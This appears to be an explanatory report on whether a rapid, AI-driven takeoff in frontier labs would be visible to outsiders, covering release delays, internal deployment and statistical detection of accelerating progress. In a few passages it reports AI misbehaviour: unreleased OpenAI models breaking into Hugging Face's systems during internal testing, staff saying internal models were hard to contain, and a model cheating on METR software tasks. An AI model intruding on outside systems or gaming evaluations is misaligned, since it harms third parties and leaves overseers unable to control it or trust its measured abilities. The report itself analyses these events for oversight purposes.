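# Whether a rapid AI takeoff would be visible from outside frontier labs

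## What a rapid takeoff is and what it means to see one

AI companies use their new models before releasing them. Staff may spend weeks or months testing a finished model, writing software with it and using it for parts of the research that will produce its successor. Most outsiders learn what the model can do when the company releases it. If AI began to speed up AI research by a large factor, the speedup would start inside these companies, where few outsiders could see it. Researchers disagree about how much of it outsiders would notice, and when.

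A rapid takeoff is a period in which AI capability advances several times faster than before, chiefly because AI does the research. The older name is "intelligence explosion", from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher threshold for the term, requiring AI to compress years of advances into months or less. The lower threshold of "several times faster" suits a question about detection better, because outsiders would want to notice the change well before it got that far.

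A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) counted five: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, whether or not the public also has access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reserves the phrase for systems that only the developer can use. The wider sense is more useful here because even when a lab sells a model, it can run that model internally with fewer safeguards and far more computing power than any customer gets.

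AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the work of developing AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits that work into four stages: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results. Automation comes in degrees, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI agents that run all four stages. Some stages may also be automated before others. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having good ideas and executing them, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

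### The feedback loop

In a rapid takeoff, AI systems that can do research expand a lab's effective workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which expand it again. The first expansion alone could be very large. Frontier labs employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one lab's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once models reach expert level and cost about as much to run as they do today.

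Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the loop, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more chips. Software has the shortest lag, since training a new leading model takes roughly three months and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. New chip designs take many months to reach factories and then data centres, and new factories take years. A software-driven takeoff comes from better algorithms, data and training methods on roughly the existing stock of chips. Outsiders would have the least to observe in this version because it doesn't require new chips or factories.

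Whether the loop accelerates or slows down depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, doubling the effort makes software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and the next doubling takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1, in which case the speedup fades.

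Estimates of *r* tend to be above 1 but are not conclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central figures of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values too low to sustain acceleration, and puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. Progress could also be slowed because experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and the largest training runs take three months or more regardless of the researchers' skill. As of September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automation had not reached the threshold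 for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

Labour uplift and progress speedup are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is how many times more research work staff get done with AI than without it. Progress speedup is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Labour uplift can be far larger than progress speedup. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month takeoff scenario, describes a lab whose AI coders match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. The lab's algorithms improve only four times faster, because coding is one input among several. Later in the scenario, algorithms improve ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster because roughly half of it comes from adding chips, which still arrive at the usual rate.

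Even careful writers can confuse a larger growth factor with faster progress. Stix and colleagues give a rough example in which algorithmic efficiency normally grows threefold a year and AI "triples" that to ninefold, so that a year's gains take six months. Because efficiency compounds, ninefold growth is two years of ordinary gains in one year, so progress is only twice as fast. Progress three times as fast would mean 27-fold growth a year, and an ordinary year's gains would take four months.

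### Three questions about visibility

Whether a takeoff is visible depends on who is looking. The public, rival labs, governments and invited evaluators (outside organisations that a lab allows to test its models) have very different views of the same company. Whatever its merits as a forecast, *AI 2027* illustrates this with a takeoff that Washington and Beijing can see in the spring but London cannot. In January of the story, the leading lab withholds its best model. Its full capabilities are known only to the team that built it, the lab's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies. By May, the US president has been briefed on the next model, but Britain's AI testing institute knows nothing about it, because the lab had promised to share models before deployment and defined deployment as external. Evaluators get a smaller version in July, a week before the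 public does.

A released model that completes a month-long research project unaided shows a high level of capability but not a faster rate of progress, because capability may have climbed steadily to that point. To detect a change in the rate, an observer needs at least three dated measurements on a common scale. Two give a slope, and the third shows whether it has changed. Even a steeper slope does not identify its cause, since a lab that doubled its stock of chips or had one very good idea would also progress faster for a while. The cause affects what comes next, because an acceleration from extra chips lasts as long as the chip deliveries, while one driven by the feedback loop could build on itself.

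Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore keep separate metrics for how much of the research AI does and for how fast AI improves. Outsiders have much better access to the metrics of improvement because they can test released models. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes many of the best indicators of automation as proprietary, including the number of experiments AI agents run, how those experiments fail and the share of code that agents write.

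How soon outsiders learn of a takeoff also matters, and a given delay matters more when progress is faster. If progress sped up tenfold, three-month-old news would be as out of date as news from two and a half years ago is at the earlier pace. A model's effects can also begin before its release. In January 2025 the independent evaluator METR argued, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that theft or internal misuse of an unreleased model can harm the public, and that labs that announce models only on release impose those risks without the public's knowledge.

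### How to judge a signal

A signal's usefulness depends on its delay, its false alarms and its likelihood ratio. The delay is the time between a change inside a lab and the moment an outsider could detect it. A false alarm occurs when the signal appears with no takeoff under way. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if a takeoff is under way divided by its probability if none is.

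The likelihood ratio determines how far a signal should change an observer's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the signal are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The table compares a weak signal with a strong one for an observer who initially puts the chance that a takeoff has begun at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
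|---|---|---|
| Chance of the signal if a takeoff is under way | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of the signal if not | 50% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 10 |
| Belief in a takeoff after seeing the signal | 12% | 53% |
| Belief in a takeoff after not seeing it | 8% | 6% |

The weak signal might be a jump in a lab's spending on chips, which is fairly likely in a takeoff but nearly as likely in any boom year. It raises the observer's estimate of the chance of a takeoff from 10% to 12%. The strong signal misses half of all takeoffs, but it raises the same estimate above 50% because it gives far fewer false alarms. In 1,000 such situations, 900 contain no takeoff, and the weak signal goes off in 450 of those while the strong one goes off in 45.

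In this example, not seeing the strong signal is only weak evidence against a takeoff, and an observer who has watched for it should still put the chance of one at about 6%.

Many weak signals can together provide strong evidence if they are independent, because their ratios then multiply. About 13 independent signals with a ratio of 1.2 would match one with a ratio of 10. But signals from the AI industry are rarely independent. A surge of investor enthusiasm, for example, raises chip orders, power demand, hiring and salaries together, so those four increases amount to one piece of evidence.

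### Would a takeoff stay hidden?

Stix and colleagues give the most developed case that a rapid takeoff could happen out of outsiders' sight. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a lab may earn more by using a model that can replace them than by selling it. If the first company to build human-level AI takes most of the market, selling the best model also strengthens a lab's competitors. Outsiders have relied on new hardware as a sign of major advances, but a software-driven takeoff needs little of it. Stix and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion inside a company "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

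*AI 2027* presents a similar view as a story. Its authors have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later, so the order of events deserves more attention than the dates. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also expects the first human-level AI to stay a closely guarded secret for some months. It guesses that frontier capabilities are typically announced three to nine months after they first exist.

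Sceptics doubt that labs would keep a takeoff secret. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people "overrate the chances" of secrecy, because labs compete fiercely and must show growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. Some of the other researchers thought secrets would get out anyway, through staff who change jobs, through espionage, or because a rival makes the same discovery. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also cites the size of the workforce and the difficulty of hiding data centres, but still calls a secret takeoff plausible, if somewhat unlikely.

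The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Even in *AI 2027*, the public gets a powerful model about six months after the lab starts to withhold its best one. The dispute is over how much can happen in six months. That is enough time for only two rounds of improvement if each requires a new three-month training run, but for many more if a lab can improve one model continuously, as the scenario assumes.

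In interviews in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers whether organisations would release AI that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep it to themselves. Seventeen expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had left them, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

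That headline figure is imprecise. Of the 20 people the paper counts as giving a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The paper does not reconcile this count with the headline figure, but "increasingly reserved" probably includes some of the mixed answers. One researcher expected labs to sell smaller models trained to imitate the best one, which would let the public test a product but give them a poor idea of the model it imitated.

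The sample was small and not random, and an AI model sorted the answers using the transcripts. The answers are also forecasts of company behavior made more than a year ago, which can't replace evidence of what companies have done since. The reasons people gave are probably more useful than the head count. Protecting a competitive lead came up in 12 interviews, better use of scarce computing power in ten, and security in six. On the other side, financial pressure to release came up in ten.

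Two participants suggested that a decision to withhold top models would be a milestone to watch for. It would be a fairly weak one by the standard above, because a lab that was short of chips or worried about misuse might hold back its best model even if no takeoff was under way.

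## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

A lab's release delay is the time between a model's first serious internal use and its public release. Outsiders can measure it when labs publish both dates, as they occasionally do. They would rather know the capability gap, the difference between the best internal and best public models, measured in months of progress at the earlier pace, but the delay is easier to study. The delay builds up over several steps.

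### From a usable model to a public one

A model can be useful before its training ends. Labs save copies, called checkpoints or snapshots, at intervals during training, and staff can use one while training continues. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case. The company had been training a new model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September it began using the model on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and it switched to a further-trained version partway through. Four days is far too short to train a leading model from scratch, so the company was probably doing a late stage of training on an existing model.

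It is hard to say when serious internal use of an unfinished model begins. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the jobs a model does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the lab's core infrastructure. By that definition, internal deployment would begin when a checkpoint starts writing training code, not when a few engineers try it out. Labs may define it differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the blurred boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let a lab run a working internal system outside the rules.

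Staff can get a promising checkpoint very quickly. In 2025 Stix and colleagues found it unclear whether labs assessed models before internal use as they did before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's first such assessment before internal use, arranged because early signs in training suggested very strong abilities. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, then gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026. The check therefore delayed staff access by about a day, while the public waited months for a comparable model.

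Most labs do not publish the date they start using a model internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that "appear" to have had internal use before release. It also notes that a company may use a system internally without ever releasing it.

Safety testing and further training usually come next, and they can take a long time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model (quoted in Willison, 2023). Labs can shorten this step by testing several versions while training continues, but unexpected test results lengthen it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically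 over cybersecurity. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI wanted stricter security controls and safer sandboxes, the isolated environments in which labs test models.

The best model may also be too expensive to sell, in which case a lab can sell a smaller imitation of it, made by a method called distillation. One researcher told Field and colleagues to expect this because the largest models are uneconomical to serve and competitors could distil them too. Distillation adds a step before release, though falling costs can make that step unnecessary. Sometimes the public gets an older version instead. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher explained in July 2025 that the company's new ChatGPT agent came from the same training system as an unreleased model that had just excelled at a mathematics competition, but that the agent ran on an earlier version with an older base model.

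Government reviews can also delay a release. Anthropic's outside testers for Mythos Preview included government organisations. Even short reviews are expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in June by Willison (2026), argued that labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay cuts into that period.

A lab may release a model to some people before others. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. In late May, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to add partners and make similar models widely available. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Both are the same underlying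 model, but Fable 5 has added safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The gap also depends on where an observer lives, because companies have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK, or not released them there at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined this pattern in 375 releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026.

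### Known release delays

Each case below has a slightly different starting point, so the table separates published dates from inferences. A delay is marked "at least" if the model was still unreleased on the last date given.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the lab | Availability outside | Delay | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished by August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Both dates, but the date of first internal use is unknown |
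| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | Result announced July 2025 | None planned for "several months" | Several months, as planned | The result and the plan; the actual delay is uncertain |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use from 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Both dates |
| Claude Mythos Preview, to a comparable public model | Same | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Both dates; that the models are comparable is an inference |
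| GPT-6 Astra | In development by 10 August 2026 | Broad release still to come on 1 September | At least 3 weeks | Both dates, from news reports; internal use may have begun earlier |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Training data extend to June 2026 | Public release, 1 September 2026 | At most about 3 months from the finished model | The data cutoff and release; the delay is an inference |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Heavy use from 1 September 2026 | Unreleased on 8 September | At least 1 week | Both dates |

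OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about three months before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT ran on an older model. People who used ChatGPT to judge the state of AI that winter were therefore assessing the previous generation of models.

The Mathematical Olympiad case shows why an announcement can't always be matched to a release. In an announcement reproduced by Willison, OpenAI described an experimental research model and ruled out releasing anything with its level of mathematical ability for several months. An OpenAI researcher later said a release by the end of the year was possible. Neither statement establishes when the public got the same capability, and a later product might have matched it without being the same model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published a gold-level model that autumn for anyone to download, OpenAI had apparently still not released a configuration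 that could do as well.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the company could not have finished training the model before June. The finished model was at most about three months old when Anthropic released it on 1 September. Staff could also have used earlier checkpoints. Anthropic monitored internal use of the model before the release but does not say when that use began.

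The public learned about Mythos Preview sooner than the three to nine months that the AI Futures Project guessed was typical. NDTV relayed an Axios report about the unreleased model by 30 March, five weeks after Anthropic staff got it, and Anthropic published detailed test results a week later. The public got a comparable model at the short end of the three-to-nine-month range.

These cases probably understate the typical delay. A model that a lab never mentions can't appear in the table, and a lab with a large lead to protect would have the most reason to stay quiet. METR took a more direct approach in its *Progress Report* (2026), testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rather than waiting for the companies to announce them.

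### Results and accidents that exposed unreleased models

Labs sometimes reveal an unreleased model because they want to publish something it has done. The clearest example involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the model behind the proof was not publicly available.

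OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of the model as agents that could exchange messages, run code and search a stored copy of the internet. The agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into a form a computer could check. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

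OpenAI called the new model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". On 1 September, the day it began using the new model, OpenAI was still telling the public that Astra would soon be broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So for at least that week, OpenAI's best internal model was more capable than one that most customers were still waiting for.

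This is strong evidence about the level of capability inside OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. OpenAI wrote of a "step change" on its benchmarks but published no scores in the announcement, and it reported no comparison run giving an older model the same 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Some of the achievement must have come from the size of the effort. A side result may be a better guide to the model's own ability. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

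The proof also doesn't show why the model was better. More chips, a new training method or AI systems doing much of the research could each have produced the improvement. OpenAI had started the agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, then moved many to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made it look promising. The lack of other solutions that week is therefore only weak evidence that the other problems were out of reach.

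Such results, placed in order, can seem to show a rate of progress. The Olympiad model solved five of six problems in July 2025, enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with a research version of Claude that the company had not released. Going from a school competition to one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 16 months is very fast progress.

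But these results do not form a scale, because they came from two companies that used different amounts of computing power on problems whose difficulty nobody can measure in equal steps. Each date also shows only that a capability existed by then. A lab may have had it for months before anyone tried the right problem. To tell whether progress has accelerated, an observer needs to know when capabilities first appeared, and published results rarely include those dates.

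The cryptography findings of December 2026 have the same limitation, but the secrecy was more deliberate. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, so officials knew about this capability well before the public did.

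The companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). There are good security reasons for this, but an outsider would need the timelines to tell a sudden jump from a steady climb. It is also unclear whether the models are still unreleased, since the companies said only that they were unreleased at the time of testing. The two labs made such findings separately, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in this area. It could also mean that both had started looking harder.

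The public has learned of some unreleased models by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* discussed the incident alongside one involving Anthropic. In late August, OpenAI acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

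The public could learn of this event partly because it had a victim outside the lab. If the models had broken into only OpenAI's own systems, disclosure would have depended much more on the company. The incident showed that unreleased models could carry out a real intrusion and that OpenAI's controls had not stopped them. But its timing depended on when those controls failed as well as when the models became capable enough, so a similar accident could happen after years of steady progress or in the first weeks of a takeoff.

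Mythos Preview is a partial exception because Anthropic commented on both the rate of progress and its cause. The company reported gains above its earlier trend and attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any previous model. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's judgement about the cause, because they could not determine it from the model's abilities alone.

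### Models that staff think unsafe to release

In a late November 2026 news report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

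Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That change would matter most for visibility, because the public would lose its main way of testing what the labs have.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed that stronger internal models exist or confirmed how much stronger they are.

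Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and the mathematical results and the Hugging Face incident independently confirm that powerful unreleased models exist. The rest is harder to check. "Many employees" could be a small minority, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves. Staff who favour a pause might stress the danger, and people with shares in a lab might welcome claims that its secret models are astonishing.

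"Far more powerful" is also vague. It could mean a few months of progress at the earlier pace or more than a year. The sources did describe rapid advances, including in AI research, and said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. That is suggestive, but surprise is a poor measure of the rate of progress, because one excellent idea might shock researchers as much as the start of a takeoff.

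### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Safety and security concerns have clearly delayed releases, but they do not always widen the gap between unreleased and public models. The gap widens when a lab gives staff a finished model but withholds it from customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Delaying training, as Anthropic says it did with its recent model, makes staff wait too. Outsiders see a late release in either case. OpenAI's Astra pause was probably a mixture of the two, since it stopped only some of the work.

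Scarce computing power and the value of a research lead give labs more consistent reasons for secrecy. A lab can't serve customers with chips it is using for internal research, and the Navier–Stokes effort gives some idea of how much computing power such research can absorb in four days. Announcing a model can also help competitors before anyone uses it. Charnock and colleagues note that rivals could learn of a new training run from information about a lab's internal models, well before the release.

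But labs also need money, which discourages them from holding models back. Ball's argument against government delays applies equally to delays that labs choose. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to show fast-growing sales. The industry is also building data centres on the assumption that it will sell AI services to the whole world. That construction would be hard to justify if the best models served only a few hundred researchers.

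Competition limits how long a lab can hold back its best models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a capability score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on this index. If a lab stopped improving its public models, open-weight models might catch up in about that time, and rival labs could do so sooner. This pressure would be weaker if the leading labs all held back together. It might also weaken if open-weight developers rely on training their models on the outputs of closed ones, because they would have less to copy.

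Labs also learn from users. OpenAI credited lessons from ChatGPT and from its own adversarial testing for improvements to GPT-4. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that companies often fix problems after public use exposes them, and that internal models do not get this scrutiny. This benefit of release is probably smaller than revenue, because a lab can get some of the same information from its own staff or a few early customers.

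Under pressure to release, labs have so far mostly withheld the most dangerous uses of their models rather than whole models. This makes a takeoff somewhat easier for outsiders to detect. For example, Anthropic's extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 target areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so outsiders can still test much of the coding and scientific reasoning that would matter most for AI research.

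That balance might not last through a takeoff, because a model that could greatly speed up research would be more valuable for internal use and probably more dangerous to release. The lab would still need revenue, but it might be able to earn it without selling the model. Some of Mills's interviewees favour keeping frontier models inside the top companies and giving outsiders access through products for science, mathematics or business. Customers could then buy some of what the best model produced but couldn't test the model directly.

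## How a release delay hides acceleration

An outsider can correct for a fixed release delay while progress is steady. If they know that labs release models four months late, they can add four months of ordinary progress to the best public model to estimate the best internal one fairly well. If progress has sped up, this estimate is too low, because progress has been fastest in the four months the outsider can't see.

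### A simple model of the delay

Let *s*(*t*) be a lab's progress speedup in month *t*, so that *s* = 1 is the earlier pace and *s* = 2 is twice that pace. Adding up *s* over time (taking its integral) gives the lab's total progress, in months of progress at the earlier pace. If the release delay is *L* months, the public has in month *t* what the lab had in month *t* − *L*. The capability gap is whatever the lab has added since then:

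gap = ∫ *s*(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = *t* − *L* to *u* = *t*

This treats capability as a single quantity and assumes that labs eventually release everything. A lab that sells a weaker imitation of its best model effectively has a longer delay. The inputs below are illustrative.

If a lab releases each model four months after building it, its public models trail its internal ones by four months of progress. If the lab then starts progressing twice as fast, the gap grows to eight months of progress at the earlier pace, even though the delay is still four months.

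The gap grows much more if the speedup compounds. Suppose *s* starts at 2 and doubles every four months, reaching 16 after a year. Total progress after *t* months is then about 11.54 × (2^(*t*/4) − 1). After 12 months, the lab has made about 81 months of progress at the earlier pace, or nearly seven years. The public has what the lab had in month 8, which is about 35 months of progress. The gap of 46 months is larger than all the progress the public has seen since the takeoff began.

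Outsiders who noticed the acceleration would still underestimate it. In month 12, public models would be improving at eight times the earlier pace, and the lab's internal models at 16 times the earlier pace. If outsiders corrected for the release delay by adding four months at the public pace, they would estimate 67 months of progress, 14 fewer than the lab had made.

The next table varies the delay. In the compounding case, the lab's total after a year is always 81 months.

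| Release delay | Gap at the earlier pace | Gap at a steady double pace | Public progress after a year of compounding | Gap after a year of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 4 | 54 | 27 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 35 | 46 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 21 | 60 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 12 | 69 |

Even a two-month delay hides a third of the year's progress in the compounding case, because so much of that progress comes at the end.

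The delay could also grow during a takeoff. The speedup visible to the public is the lab's speedup when it developed the newly released models, multiplied by one minus the number of months the delay grows each month. If a lab works twice as fast but its delay grows by half a month every month, public models still improve at the old pace.

At first the public would see a slowdown. Suppose the delay is four months when the takeoff begins and grows to ten over the following year. For the first eight months, outsiders would see only models from before the takeoff, with progress at half the usual rate. Over the whole year, the public would see 8 months of progress, measured at the pre-takeoff pace, while the lab made 24. A lab could not keep lengthening the delay for long without falling behind its rivals' public models, and hiding a larger speedup would require the delay to grow even faster.

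Shortening the delay has the opposite effect and can cause false alarms. If labs cut their delay from six months to three over half a year, public progress during that time looks one and a half times as fast, even if the pace inside the labs hasn't changed. An outsider needs the dates of first internal use to rule this out.

### How many releases it takes to detect a change

Outsiders must also work from a few releases, each with an imprecise score. The usual method is to fit a straight line through the scores and compare its slope with the old one. For *n* releases spaced *d* months apart, the standard error of the fitted slope is

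σ / (*d* √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12))

where σ is the typical scatter of a score around the line, in months of progress. With illustrative values of σ = 1.5 and *d* = 2, the standard error is 0.53 for three releases and 0.34 for four. A doubling of the pace raises the slope from 1 to 2. That increase is 1.9 standard errors with three releases and 3.0 with four, so an observer who wants at least two standard errors needs about four releases.

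If the lab finishes the first of these models as the speedup begins, the public gets that model in month 4 and the fourth model in month 10. The observer therefore detects the change after about 10 months, when the lab has already made 20 months of progress.

| Speedup | Releases needed | Months until detection | Lab's progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8 | 18 | 22.5 months |
| 1.5 | 5 | 12 | 18 months |
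| 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 months |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 24 months |
| Starts at 2, doubles every 4 months | 3 | 8 | 35 months |

Outsiders detect larger speedups sooner, but by then the lab has usually made at least as much progress as it would have made before they detected a smaller one. More frequent releases would help only a little. With monthly releases, an observer would need five to detect a twofold speedup, and would detect it in month 8 instead of month 10. Doubling the noise would delay detection to month 12.

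These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they hold only if the observer knows the old pace exactly and errors in the scores are independent. Under those assumptions, a two-standard-error rule with four releases would detect a doubling of the pace about five times in six and would wrongly flag a steady trend about once in 44. A flag is therefore about 37 times as likely under a doubling as under a steady trend, which makes it very strong evidence that the pace has changed. It is much weaker evidence of a takeoff, because the slope could have steepened for other reasons.

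### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best public data for this kind of analysis probably come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark rarely shows a trend over several years, because early models score near zero on a hard one and later models score near 100% on an easy one. But many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, and Epoch uses these overlaps to work out how much harder one benchmark is than another and put every model and benchmark on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations among the method's uses. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

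The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. According to Epoch, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, which tests machine-learning problems. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores alone, without using release dates. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

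Each rating has a fairly wide 90% interval. Barry (2026) explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch changed its statistical method partly to give these intervals a sounder basis. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The best public score has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so this is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.7 months of progress. Thirteen models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. The illustrative values of σ and *d* above are therefore about right.

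Epoch also publishes a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. In early June 2026, the trend was at 162.0 and the top of the band was at 166.9. If the pace of public progress doubled then, new records would rise above the band after about five months. Adding a four-month release delay gives nine months, close to the ten months from the simple model.

Results depend on which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the ratings from only software or only mathematics benchmarks. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A takeoff might show up first in the software scores, since coding is a large part of AI research.

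The tests closest to AI research can be much noisier than the index. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. R&D World reported 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

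### What public scores have shown

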